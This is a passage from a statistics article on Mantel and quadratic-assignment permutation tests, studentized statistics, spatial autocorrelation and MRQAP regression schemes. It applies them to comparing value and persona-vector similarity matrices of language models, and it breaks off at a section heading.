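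Comparing five value representations with eight generalization matrices takes 40 tests. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00125. With 500 relabellings, the default in Simpson's program, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, so no result could be significant. With 9,999 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is below the corrected threshold.

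Randomly drawn orders can repeat one another or reproduce the original order, which makes (b + 1)/(m + 1) slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth found that it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2% when the statistic has only 1,000 possible distinct results. The effect is negligible for matrices of 66 values, and for matrices of four values it is easier to list all 24 orders.

### The size of the correlation and the result of the test

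The "Mantel r" or "Mantel ρ" that papers often report is an ordinary matrix correlation, with no adjustment for dependence. The test uses relabelling only to compute the p-value.

For instance, Liu and colleagues used the Mantel test to compare persona-vector matrices from Olmo-3.1-32B-SFT and a version of Qwen-3-8B with value-neutral fine-tuning, both covering the 266 values from *Values in the Wild*. They report a Mantel ρ of 0.82, which they interpret as strong shared structure. This ρ is an ordinary correlation across the 35,245 pairs of matching entries, so it measures how closely the matrices agree but not how easily chance could produce that agreement.

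Geng and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for their correlation of 0.77 between human and model personality traits. The correlations under relabelling had a standard deviation of only 0.0037, which is what 73,920 independent entries would give. The two matrices therefore seem to have few trait effects that could line up by chance. This is probably because each trait is a scale between two poles, such as joyful and miserable, and which pole counts as positive is arbitrary. There is then little reason to expect any trait to correlate positively with all the others.

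Another experiment in the same study shows that a p-value is a poor guide to the size of a correlation. The researchers made trait vectors in several ways and compared the methods on 220 traits. Prompts that named a fictional character as well as the trait gave a correlation of 0.775 with the human matrix, while prompts with the trait alone gave 0.635. None of 10,000 relabellings reached either figure, so both p-values are 1/10,001. In the four-value example, the correlation is higher, at 0.886, but so is the p-value, at 0.125.

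### Strong and weak null hypotheses

A small p-value is evidence against a null hypothesis, but the Mantel test has two candidates for this role. Shi and Ding (2024), in *Asymptotic theory for the quadratic assignment procedure*, define them with a model in which each unit i has two features, R_i and S_i. The entries of the matrices are functions of these features:

a_ij = α(R_i, R_j) and b_ij = β(S_i, S_j)

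The functions α and β are symmetric, so the order of i and j makes no difference. The features can be single numbers or long vectors, and different units are independent draws from one population. In a comparison of two language models, R_i could be the vector for value i in the first model and S_i its vector in the second, with the cosine as both α and β. A researcher needs only the two matrices to run the test, not the features or functions behind them.

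The strong null hypothesis is that R and S are independent. For two language models, this would mean that the way one represents a value carries no information about the way the other does. The weak null hypothesis is only that the entries a_ij and b_ij are uncorrelated in the population. The strong null implies the weak one, but not vice versa.

An example with four values shows the difference. Suppose each entry is the sum of the effects of its two values. In matrix A, the effects of values 1 to 4 are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and in matrix B they are 0, 1, 0 and −1.

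| Pair | Entry in A | Entry in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | −1 |

The correlation is exactly zero, but the matrices are related, because every value that has an effect in one has none in the other, and wherever A has an entry of 0, B does too. In a population of values like these, the weak null would be true and the strong null would be false.

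Joint relabelling is designed for the strong null. If the two sets of features are independent, the actual matching of names is one of n! equally likely matchings, and its correlation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The test is then exact, meaning its false-positive rate doesn't exceed 5% for any number of values. This argument also requires the values to be exchangeable, which is often doubtful when someone has compiled the list.

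Researchers who ask whether a representation predicts behaviour usually care about the weak null, because they want to know whether more similar values affect each other more. Rejecting the strong null doesn't establish this, since the matrices could be related in some other way. A high p-value doesn't show that the matrices are independent either, because a correlation can miss a nonlinear relationship. *Mantel’s method* gives the same warning about distances in space and time.

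### Why the plain correlation can fail

Under the weak null, joint relabelling can give the wrong standard deviation because of what each value contributes to the matrix correlation. When the entries of both matrices are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, value i's contribution, c_i, is the average product of corresponding entries of A and B over all pairs that include i. The matrix correlation is the average of these n contributions.

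Shi and Ding prove that, for large n and a true correlation of zero, the variance of the matrix correlation is about 4var(c)/n. Under the strong null, var(c) equals r_A·r_B, where r_A and r_B are the correlations between pairs that share a value in A and in B, so the variance is about 4r_A·r_B/n. This agrees with the earlier formula for dependent entries when n is large. Relabelling gives each value in A a random partner in B, so the correlations after relabelling have this variance whether or not the strong null is true.

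If only the weak null is true, var(c) can be larger or smaller than r_A·r_B. It is larger when values with extreme effects in one matrix also tend to have extreme effects in the other, in directions that cancel out overall. This could happen if some values had vague descriptions that gave erratic results in both matrices. The test would then reject the weak null too often.

The researchers show both errors with simulated matrices whose entries are sums of two features, divided by √2. In this set-up the relabelled correlations, multiplied by √n, have a variance of 1, whereas the true variance is the average of R²S².

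In the first simulation, each unit receives a random angle U between 0 and 2π, with R = √2 sin U and S = √2 cos U. The points (R, S) lie on a circle, as in the four-value example, so a unit with an extreme R has an S near zero. The features are dependent but uncorrelated, and the true variance is 1/2. In the second simulation, U lies between −2π and 2π, R is proportional to sinh(3U), and S is √2 cos U. Because sinh grows very quickly, R is close to zero for most units and extreme for those with U near either end of its range, where S is near its maximum. The correlation is again zero, but the true variance is about 1.90.

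In large samples, these variances imply that a two-sided 5% test would reject the weak null only 0.6% of the time in the first case, which makes real relationships harder to detect. In the second case, it would reject about 15.5% of the time, which produces false discoveries.

### The studentized statistic

The remedy is to divide the correlation by an estimate of its own standard error, both for the original matrices and after each relabelling. Apart from a factor close to 1, which is the same for every relabelling, the studentized statistic is

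t = √n · mean(c_i) / (2 · √mean(c_i²))

The denominator is large when a few values contribute much more than the rest. Shi and Ding prove that for large n, under the weak null, t has a standard normal distribution, and that relabelling produces the same distribution. In both simulations, the two distributions matched well after studentizing. The test is still exact under the strong null, because the argument for exactness applies to any statistic. Under the weak null, its false-positive rate approaches 5% as the number of values grows. Shi and Ding therefore recommend the studentized version, and they extend the result to regression with several matrices.

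The four-value example shows that studentizing can change how relabellings rank. Computed from products of deviations from the average rank, the contributions of the four values are 3.58, 1.58, 1.58 and 3.58, giving a t of 0.93. Swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 lowers the correlation to 0.43 but makes the contributions more even, and t rises to 0.97. No other relabelling reaches 0.93, so the one-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. The guarantee for the weak null is of little use with so few values.

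The average of the c_i cannot exceed the square root of their average square, so t cannot exceed √n/2, apart from the same factor. With 15 values or fewer, t cannot reach 1.96, the usual threshold from the normal distribution. A study of Schwartz's ten values would therefore have to get its p-value from relabelling.

The guarantee for the weak null also has conditions that some value matrices do not meet. The theory covers Pearson correlations between symmetric matrices, but many studies of values use Spearman correlations, and a generalization matrix is not symmetric. The theory also requires the contributions c_i to vary beyond the variation that comes from individual pairs. This condition fails when the strong null is true and either matrix lacks value effects. The evenly spaced circle of Abootorabi and colleagues has no value effects, and subtracting the average vector removes most of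 them from a table of cosines. Shi and Ding leave cases where the condition fails to future work, although the test is still exact under the strong null.

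## When does shuffling the labels give a wrong answer?

Joint relabelling gives valid p-values only if the values are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their names would not change the probability of the data under the null hypothesis. Values sampled at random from a large pool would be exchangeable, because the order of sampling carries no information about the data. Values are not exchangeable when their names carry information about both matrices. For example, anyone can guess from the names "medical guidance" and "legal guidance" that these two values will have similar entries, whichever model or method produced the matrix.

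Ecologists and geneticists have studied this failure closely, using sites on a map instead of values. Nearby sites tend to have similar soil, weather and wildlife, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation.

### Unrelated variables on the same map

Guillot and Rousset (2012), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of variables that were independent of each other but that each varied smoothly across a square one unit wide. One variable might be altitude and the other the frequency of a gene. In their model, the correlation between one variable's measurements at two sites falls with the distance h between the sites:

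exp(−h/κ)

The parameter κ controls how far the resemblance extends. For sites 0.1 apart, the correlation is 0.72 when κ is 0.3 and 0.87 when κ is 0.7. For sites 0.5 apart, the corresponding correlations are 0.19 and 0.49. When κ is zero, there is no autocorrelation.

The researchers measured both variables at the same 50 or 200 sites, computed the differences between all pairs of sites, and ran a Mantel test with 10,000 relabellings. They did this for 200 simulated data sets in each condition. They also ran the partial Mantel test, which many ecologists recommended as the remedy for autocorrelation. It removes the straight-line effect of geographical distance from both matrices and correlates what remains. In a third experiment, they added a linear trend to each variable, like a temperature that changes steadily with distance from the sea, and ran the partial test again. These are the false-positive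 rates of nominal 5% tests:

| Sites | κ | Mantel test | Partial Mantel test | Partial test, variables with a trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 19% | 12% | 23.5% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 30.5% | 24.5% | 40% |
| 200 | 0 | 3% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 0.3 | 35% | 35.5% | 45.5% |
| 200 | 0.7 | 48.5% | 55% | 57.5% |

With 200 data sets per condition, the larger percentages have a margin of error of about seven points, so small differences between columns mean little. High rates also occur with realistic settings. Guillot and Rousset took the real altitudes of 196 sites in Cameroon and simulated an unrelated variable with the autocorrelation an earlier study had estimated for parasitic worm infections. The partial Mantel test was significant in 27.5% of the simulations.

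Joint relabelling preserves a matrix's internal structure but attaches it to different names, which causes the error. In the original data, two neighbouring sites have similar altitudes and similar gene frequencies simply because they are neighbours. After relabelling, they still have similar gene frequencies, but their altitudes now come from two random sites that may be far apart. The relabelled correlations therefore show how well two smooth maps match when their smooth regions no longer coincide. Correlations between two independent smooth maps of the same area vary much more than these relabelled correlations do. According to Guillot and Rousset, the test implicitly rejects the absence of spatial structure, not the independence of the variables.

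The partial test fails because a linear effect of distance explains little of the variation in a smooth random surface. The residuals have almost as much spatial structure as the original data, and shuffling the labels still breaks it up. Four published variants of the partial test gave nearly identical results. The partial test did work when a linear trend was the only spatial structure (the κ = 0 rows), but few real data sets are that simple.

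### Structure in one matrix is harmless

Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods*, repeated these simulations but varied the autocorrelation of each variable separately. When only one variable had autocorrelation, the false-positive rate stayed at or below 5%. When κ exceeded about 0.2 in both variables, the rate rose to as much as about 40% for the Mantel test and 30% for the partial Mantel test. In regressions with several autocorrelated predictors, the rate reached about 55%. Value effects likewise cause errors only when both matrices have them.

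The researchers found the same pattern in simulated evolution. They simulated two unrelated species, each with 12 populations in a row, for 100 generations, then compared the genetic differences between populations in one species with those in the other. The Mantel test gave too many false positives when neighbouring populations exchanged migrants in both species, but not when they did so in only one.

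Quilodrán and colleagues suggest a stricter significance threshold when both matrices have autocorrelation. A false-positive rate of 40% is eight times the intended 5%, so they would divide 0.05 by eight and require a p-value below 0.00625. This correction, which they describe as conservative, works only if the false-positive rate falls in proportion to the threshold. If the true and relabelled correlations are both normally distributed around zero, a 40% false-positive rate in a one-sided test means that the true correlations are spread 6.5 times as widely as the relabelled ones. The stricter threshold would then reduce the rate only to 35%.

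A better solution is to shuffle in a way that keeps the autocorrelation. On a regular grid, one can slide one map across the other. Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure*, developed a method that also works for irregularly placed sites. It has four steps:

1. Decide which sites count as neighbours, and record this in a table of weights.
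2. Compute from this table a set of map patterns, ranging from broad gradients to fine patchworks, and express each variable as a weighted sum of them.
3. Create random versions of the variable in which each pattern explains the same share of the variance as before, and recompute the distance matrix for each version.
4. Compare the original matrix correlation with the correlations from these random versions.

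The random maps are as smooth as the original, but their high and low regions are in different places. In tests on matrices built from five variables at 225 sites, with 1,000 simulations for each condition, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5% even with strong autocorrelation, and the method detected real relationships about as often as the ordinary tests did. However, the method depends on the choice of neighbours. With the wrong table of weights, the false-positive rate was 11.5%. Choosing the table from five candidates by how well each explained the data lowered the rate to 4.9%.

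Adding sites made the problem worse in Guillot and Rousset's study but reduced it in Crabot and colleagues' study. This is probably because Guillot and Rousset packed more sites into the same smooth landscape, so each new site resembled those already there. Crabot and colleagues defined autocorrelation through neighbouring sites, so a larger sample contained more regions that varied independently.

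### Families of similar values

These results extend to values only by analogy, because the simulations involved only maps and populations. But Guillot and Rousset expect any form of autocorrelation to cause the same error, and they mention species, which resemble each other when they share a recent ancestor. Values can also form related groups, such as medical, legal and professional guidance in Liu and colleagues' list.

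Values with similar descriptions tend to get similar example responses, and so similar vectors in any model. They may also get similar training data, and so similar rows in a generalization matrix. The same groups of values then look similar in both matrices.

As a result, entries within families can be high in both matrices. Suppose eight values form four pairs of near-duplicates, and both matrices have an entry of 1 for near-duplicates and 0 for all other pairs. The matrix correlation is 1. Eight values can be split into four pairs in 105 ways, so a random relabelling lines up the near-duplicates with probability 1/105, and the p-value is 0.0095. The result is significant even though the matrices agree only on which values are near-duplicates, which a reader could have worked out from the names.

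The effect can be noticeable in a larger matrix too. In the study by Liu and colleagues, if the entries for the 116 pairs with very similar descriptions were two standard deviations above the rest in both matrices, and the matrices were otherwise unrelated, their Pearson correlation would be 0.17. The effect on that study's predictions of behaviour was probably smaller, because the correlation between description similarity and the generalization matrix was only 0.05. The effect is a greater concern when researchers compare vectors from two models, especially if both models received the same prompts.

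Families also repeat information. Suppose again that a list has 33 values that each appear twice, and that pairs sharing a value correlate at 0.3 in both matrices. Apart from the entries between a value and its own copy, the data contain no more information than a 33-value matrix, for which the standard deviation of a chance correlation is about 0.11. Free relabelling treats the 66 names as separate values and gives a standard deviation of about 0.076, so a nominal 5% test would have a false-positive rate of about 18%. If neither matrix had value effects, the rate would be about 32%, because each distinct entry would appear four times.

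### Shuffling that respects families

Researchers can deal with families in at least three ways, and each tests a different null hypothesis.

Researchers can shuffle names only within families. Medical guidance may then swap names with legal guidance, but not with honest feedback. Every relabelled matrix keeps the same relationships between families, so those relationships cannot produce a low p-value. The null hypothesis is that the finer differences within families in one matrix are unrelated to those in the other. Values without close relatives never move, which makes this test weak for a list with few families. If the only families in a list were one of three values and one of two, there would be 12 possible orders, and the p-value could not fall below 1/12.

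Researchers can instead shuffle whole families of values, keeping each family's members together. For example, the three guidance values might swap places with three values about honesty. Near-duplicates remain near-duplicates in every relabelled matrix, so agreement about them no longer counts as evidence. The null hypothesis is that the relationships between families in one matrix are unrelated to those in the other. A family can only swap with another of the same size, which is a serious restriction in most real lists.

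Merging each family into one value avoids that restriction. Researchers average the vectors of each family, or the matching rows and columns of a generalization matrix, and then run an ordinary Mantel test on the shorter list of values. This tests the strong null for distinct values, under which the two matrices are independent once each family counts as one value. Merging discards all differences within families.

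For a list of 66 values in 22 families of three, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Null hypothesis | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all names freely | The matrices are unrelated, and all 66 values are exchangeable | 5 × 10⁹² |
| Shuffle within families | Differences within families are unrelated | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Shuffle whole families | Relationships between families are unrelated | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
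| Merge each family | The matrices of merged values are unrelated | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

In the example with four pairs of near-duplicates, shuffling within families or shuffling whole families leaves the correlation at 1 every time, so the p-value is 1. Merging the near-duplicates leaves four values whose matrix entries don't vary, so the correlation is undefined.

The right choice depends on what the researcher counts as a discovery. A company that wants to know whether training on medical guidance will affect legal guidance may be satisfied with a method that identifies near-duplicates. To claim that two models share a deep structure of values, a researcher must show agreement beyond near-duplicates. In either case, the researcher should define the families before looking at the results, for instance using the 0.5 cutoff that Liu and colleagues used for similar descriptions.

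A cutoff is somewhat arbitrary because similarity of meaning is a matter of degree. The method of Crabot and colleagues could avoid a cutoff by using similarity between descriptions in place of closeness on the map. Only one of the two matrices needs randomizing, so a generalization matrix could stay unchanged. But nobody appears to have tested this on values, and the 11.5% false-positive rate with the wrong neighbours shows that a poor measure of meaning could make the method unreliable.

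### Ten values on Schwartz's circle

Very short lists cause a different problem because they have few distinct arrangements. Han and colleagues compared the internal representations of three models with Schwartz's circle of ten human values. For each value, they had one vector from responses to ordinary prompts and another from responses to prompts that told the model to prioritize that value. They extracted the main direction common to both vectors and called it the shared axis.

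They measured agreement with orthogonal Procrustes analysis rather than a matrix correlation. This method rotates and rescales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, and gives an R² of 1 for a perfect fit. They compared the fit of the shared axes with the fit of random directions at right angles to one another, and with the fit of the shared axes after shuffling the value names. They did this for the ten values and for Schwartz's four broader domains of values, such as openness to change and conservation.

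| Model | Points compared | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 domains | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 domains | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.464 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 domains | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 values | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 values | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 values | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

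Four evenly spaced points have only 4!/8 = 3 distinct arrangements if the method allows rotations and reflections, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/3. With rotations alone, the minimum would be 1/6. No result for four domains could therefore be significant in a single model, including the alignment that Han and colleagues describe as strong. The fits for the three models are not three independent tests either, since the models answered the same kinds of prompts and two of them belong to the same family.

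Ten evenly spaced values have 10!/20, or 181,440, distinct arrangements, so a very low p-value is possible. The researchers conclude that the order of the ten values matches the theory significantly better than chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 95% interval for the shared axes is 0.281 to 0.309, far above the 0.160 to 0.181 for shuffled names. But the interval for shuffled names is so narrow that it must describe the average over many shuffles, while a p-value depends on how often a single shuffle fits as well as the real names do.

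A rough calculation gives an idea of the answer. For ten points in a plane with random names, the best rotation gives an R² above t with a probability of about (1 − t)⁸. A reflection gives a second chance, so the p-value is approximately

1 − [1 − (1 − t)⁸]²

For the observed fits, this gives p-values of 0.12 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. A p-value of 0.05 would need an R² of about 0.37. The same approximation implies an average R² for shuffled names of 0.16 if the method allows reflections and 0.11 if it does not. The reported averages are 0.165 to 0.170, which suggests that the method allows reflections and that the approximation is reasonable. On these figures, the ten values fit better than a typical shuffle, but the fit is well within the range of chance. For two of the three models, it is also barely better than the fit for random directions.

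### Why a shuffle cannot show that a theory fits

Even a very low p-value would only be evidence that a model's values are related to Schwartz's circle, not that the circle describes them well. Abootorabi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 with the circle in their best case, which leaves about three quarters of the variance in the ranks unexplained.

In 1981, Hubert and Golledge proposed using the quadratic assignment procedure to test a model's fit directly. They standardized the model's matrix and the data matrix, subtracted the first from the second, and correlated the remainder with the data. If the correlation was not significant, they concluded that the model fitted. For similarities between 14 colours, the correlation was 0.379 (p = 0.01) with a one-dimensional model and 0.125 (p = 0.09) with a two-dimensional model, so they judged that two dimensions were enough.

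Krackhardt (1992), in *A Caveat on the Use of the Quadratic Assignment Procedure*, objected that this null hypothesis makes no sense. If r is the correlation between the data and the model, the correlation between the data and the remainder is always

√((1 − r)/2)

It is zero only if r is exactly 1. Any imperfection in the fit therefore disproves the null hypothesis, so no test is needed. The two figures for colours are just another way of expressing the models' correlations with the data, 0.71 and 0.97.

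Krackhardt checked whether the test is valid for judging if a model is right apart from random error. He generated data from known models, added a little error, and ran the test 1,000 times for each setting. A valid 5% test should reject a correct model in 5% of samples. For 20 objects whose matrix entries depended only on their row, the test rejected the correct model in every sample with an error weight of 0.01. For 20 points on a plane, it rejected the correct model in 0.2% of samples at the same error weight and in 100% at a weight of 0.1. He concluded that the p-value is at best a descriptive measure of fit.

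Exchangeability also fails if a theory describes the data correctly, because shuffling the labels then produces data that would almost never occur under the theory. A researcher can use relabelled matrices to find out what to expect if the theory and data are unrelated, but needs a model of the errors around the theory's predictions to find out what to expect if it is true.

### Does the test ask about the right thing?

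Other critics object that the Mantel test misses real relationships. In *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation*, Nguyen and Eisenstein (2016) simulated dialects in the Netherlands in which a word's frequency increased steadily in one direction. The Mantel test, which compared differences in frequency with distances between places, almost never detected the pattern for some directions. This is partly because, if a word becomes more common from west to east, two places far apart on a north-south line have no difference in frequency. Citing Legendre, Fortin and Borcard, they argue that the test examines whether distances correlate, not whether location and language are independent.

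Quilodrán and colleagues measured how much this matters. In one set of simulations, they gave each object two measurements correlated at 0.5 and converted both to distances. With 25 objects, the average matrix correlation was only 0.14, and the test detected the relationship 47% of the time. An ordinary correlation test on the original measurements would detect it about 73% of the time. A correlation of −0.5 also became a positive matrix correlation, because distances ignore direction. Two objects that differ a lot on both measurements have a large distance in both matrices, regardless of which object is higher on each measurement.

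They then imposed the correlation of 0.5 on the distances. With 25 objects, the average matrix correlation was 0.47, and the test detected it every time. With ten objects, the test detected a correlation 92% of the time. They conclude that the test has no power problem when the hypothesis concerns distances. However, these results overstate the power to expect with real similarity matrices, because the 45 distances among ten objects were separate random draws. The entries of a real similarity matrix depend on each other and carry less information, so ten values would not give such high power.

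The reply is still a good one for most questions about values. Whether training on one value has more effect on similar values is a question about pairs. Each generalization score describes a pair of values, and researchers have no underlying measurements of the individual values to correlate instead. Nguyen and Eisenstein accept the Mantel test for such cases, where distances are the main object of study.

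The objection is stronger when researchers compare two models, because they have the vectors behind both matrices and could test those for independence directly. Nguyen and Eisenstein recommend the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also compares two tables of similarities but first subtracts each unit's average similarity to the others. With a suitable similarity measure and enough data, it detects any kind of dependence. But they compute its p-values by shuffling, so like the Mantel test, it requires exchangeable values.

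A hypothesis about similarities does not make the values exchangeable either. Guillot and Rousset point out that distance matrices represent data about individual sites, and that any autocorrelation among the sites remains in the matrices. Likewise, medical and legal guidance will still be near-duplicates in both tables, even if a researcher has good reason to ask only about cosines.

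## How can the effect of one similarity be separated from that of another?

Medical and legal guidance have similar descriptions, so their persona vectors are probably similar too. If training on one also strengthens the other, the similarity of their persona vectors predicts this correctly, but so does the similarity of their descriptions. To find out what persona vectors add, a researcher has to compare pairs whose descriptions are equally similar and check whether training on one value strengthens the other more when their persona vectors are more similar. Multiple regression makes this comparison for all pairs at once.

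### The regression

Let g_ij be the steerability score for training on value i and testing value j. Let x_ij be the cosine between the persona vectors of the two values, and z_ij the cosine between the embeddings of their descriptions. The simplest regression is

g_ij = μ + βx_ij + γz_ij + e_ij

The coefficient β is the expected difference in score between two pairs whose persona cosines differ by 1 and whose descriptions are equally similar. If β is 0.2, a persona cosine higher by 0.1 goes with an expected score higher by 0.02. The coefficient γ describes the effect of description similarity when persona similarity is held fixed. The null hypothesis is that β is zero, whatever the value of γ.

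If all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate of β depends only on their correlations:

β = (r_gx − r_gz·r_xz) / (1 − r_xz²)

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the best activation-based similarities had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the generalization matrix, while description similarities had a rank correlation of 0.05. If the two kinds of similarity correlated with each other at 0.3, a regression on ranks would give β = 0.48 for activations and γ = −0.09 for descriptions. Descriptions predict too weakly in this study to account for the activation result. Separating the effects is harder when both predictors do well and resemble each other, as persona vectors and behavioural embeddings may, since both come from the same example responses.

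The regression controls only for the similarity that the sentence embeddings capture. If the embeddings miss some of what two descriptions have in common, β will include part of the effect of similar meaning. Adding z also doesn't make the values exchangeable, for the same reason that the partial Mantel test failed on maps.

### Adding row and column effects

The regression can also include the row effect p_i, the general influence of training on value i, and the column effect q_j, the readiness of value j to change:

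g_ij = μ + p_i + q_j + βx_ij + γz_ij + e_ij

Network researchers call these sender and receiver effects. The 49 rows and 66 columns require 114 parameters including μ, and 3,185 entries are enough to estimate them.

Including these effects changes the meaning of β, as four invented scores show. Training on honest feedback has a score of 0.30 for admitting uncertainty and 0.10 for acknowledging distress. Training on avoiding padding has scores of 0.15 and 0.05 for the same two values. Honest feedback has the larger effects overall, and admitting uncertainty is easier to shift. To remove both differences, one subtracts within each row and then between rows:

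(0.30 − 0.10) − (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.10

If the four persona cosines are 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the same subtraction gives 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. If the description cosines cancel out, these four scores imply a β of 0.10/0.4, or 0.25. The regression in effect combines all such sets of four to test whether a value affects its closest neighbours more than its general influence and their general tendency to change would predict.

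The row effects remove information that a developer may also care about. Perhaps training a model on a value has wide effects when that value's persona vector resembles all the others. Knowing this would help the developer choose which value to train on. The developer could study it separately by correlating each value's average similarity with its average effect, although 49 trained values would provide only 49 observations.

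### Four ways to shuffle

In a Mantel test, it doesn't matter which of the two matrices the researcher relabels. With three matrices, the choice matters because relabelling one breaks its connection with both of the others. MRQAP therefore has several versions, which differ in what the researcher relabels before each refit of the regression.

The researcher can relabel the outcome by shuffling the names in the generalization matrix. This preserves the correlation between the two predictors but breaks the connection between the generalization scores and both predictors. The relabelled data therefore show what to expect if neither predictor matters, not what to expect if persona vectors alone don't matter. Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders (2007), in *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions*, point out that many researchers may have used this scheme without knowing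 it, because versions 3 to 6.1 of UCINET, the main software for social network analysis, offered no other.

To relabel the raw predictor, the researcher shuffles the names in the table of persona cosines. The scores keep their relationship with the descriptions, but the correlation between the predictors falls to about zero. For example, medical and legal guidance have similar persona vectors and similar descriptions in the real data. After relabelling, their high persona cosine may belong to the pair of honest feedback and avoiding padding.

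**Relabelling the outcome's residuals.** This method, which Freedman and Lane proposed for ordinary regression in 1983, has four steps:

1. Regress the scores on description similarity alone.
2. Relabel the table of residuals, which are the parts of the scores that descriptions do not explain.
3. Add the relabelled residuals to the fitted values from step 1.
4. Regress these artificial scores on both predictors.

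The predictors keep their correlation, and the artificial scores keep roughly their original relationship with the descriptions.

**Double semi-partialling.** Dekker and colleagues apply the same idea to the predictor:

1. Regress persona similarity on description similarity.
2. Relabel the table of residuals.
3. Regress the original scores on the relabelled residuals and description similarity.

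For example, suppose the regression in step 1 predicts a persona cosine of 0.2 + 0.5z. Two values with a description cosine of z = 0.4 then have a predicted persona cosine of 0.4. If their actual persona cosine is 0.7, the residual is 0.3, and the shuffle moves this residual to another pair of names. The residuals are uncorrelated with description similarity before the shuffle and almost uncorrelated after it, so the relabelled data resemble the real data in this respect.

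| What the researcher relabels | Correlation between the predictors | Relationship between the scores and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Stays the same | Disappears |
| Raw predictor | Disappears | Stays the same |
| Outcome's residuals | Stays the same | Stays about the same |
| Predictor's residuals (double semi-partialling) | Absent before and after | Stays the same |

### Why the coefficient itself is a poor test statistic

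A change in these correlations matters because the estimated coefficient depends on them. If r_gx.z is the partial correlation between the scores and persona similarity, with description similarity held constant, and s_g and s_x are standard deviations, then

β = r_gx.z · √(1 − r_gz²) / √(1 − r_xz²) · s_g/s_x

If the two predictors correlate at 0.6, the denominator √(1 − r_xz²) is 0.8 in the real data but about 1 after relabelling the raw predictor. If the partial correlations vary equally in both cases, the relabelled coefficients have only 0.8 times the spread they should, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 12% of true null hypotheses. Relabelling the outcome causes the opposite error. If the scores and descriptions correlate at 0.6, the relabelled coefficients have 1.25 times the spread they should, and the test rejects only about 1.4% of true null hypotheses.

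Dekker and colleagues measured these errors on simulated 10-by-10 matrices, which have 90 off-diagonal entries. They varied the correlation between the predictors from 0 to 0.9 and the correlation between entries in the same row or column from 0 to 0.45. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 data sets and tested at a nominal level of 10%. When the predictors were highly correlated and β was the test statistic, tests that relabelled the outcome almost never rejected a true null hypothesis, while tests that relabelled the raw predictor almost always did.

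They then replaced β with its t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its ordinary standard error, which the two problematic square roots do not affect. With normally distributed data, the false-positive rates of all the schemes stayed between 7.5% and 12.5%, the range expected from random variation over 1,000 data sets if the true rate is 10%. They also tested an older method that takes residuals of both the outcome and the predictor, but advised against it because it always gave at least as many false positives as the Freedman–Lane method.

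The rates for both residual methods rose above 12.5% when the data were strongly skewed and the third variable created a correlation above 0.3 between the outcome and the predictor. This is a reason to check the distribution of steerability scores before using them in a regression. The earlier version of the score would have been a poor choice because it produced an entry of −6.20. If a few extreme scores remain, ranks would be safer.

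Dekker and colleagues recommend either the Freedman–Lane method or double semi-partialling, with a t-statistic. Biologists who study animal groups have adopted this advice. According to *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis*, double semi-partialling is preferable in both theory and practice.

### Studentizing matters more than the scheme

Shi and Ding later analyzed how the four schemes behave as the number of units grows. Under the weak null, which here means only that β is zero, all four have the right false-positive rate if the test statistic is properly studentized, but none does if the statistic is the coefficient itself. A researcher with many values could therefore use any of the four with a properly studentized statistic.

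A proper test of a predictor's coefficient needs a standard error that allows for dependence between pairs that share a value, which the ordinary t-statistic does not. For a symmetric table, the researcher multiplies each pair's residual by the part of the predictor that the other predictors don't explain, then averages these products over the pairs that include each value. The standard error is calculated from the variation between these averages. Standard software gives nearly the same result if the researcher treats each column of the table as a cluster and doubles the reported standard error, because every entry appears twice in a symmetric table.

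Shi and Ding illustrate the difference with 73 students who spent a weekend together in a remote camp house, wearing devices that recorded how long each pair interacted. The outcome was the interaction time of each of the 2,628 pairs, and the main predictors were the pair's average depression score and how similar the two scores were. The regression also controlled for age, gender and friendship.

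| Predictor | Normal distribution, studentized | Relabelling, coefficient | Relabelling, studentized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average depression | 0.0049 | 0.1445 | 0.0475 |
| Similarity in depression | 0.0189 | 0.2695 | 0.1695 |

Studentizing lowered the p-value for average depression from 0.14 to just below 0.05. Relabelling is useful even with a good standard error, because the p-values in the table from the normal distribution were around ten times smaller than those from relabelling. That was with 73 students, about as many as there are values in Liu and colleagues' list.

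Shi and Ding recommend relabelling the raw predictor because the resulting test is exact under the strong null for any number of units. In a regression, this null requires whatever determines persona similarity to be independent of what determines both the scores and description similarity. That is almost certainly false, because persona vectors and descriptions both depend on what a value means. Exactness is therefore of little use for the question about persona vectors, and the choice of scheme depends on how each performs with a limited number of values.

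### Dekker and Krause's simulations

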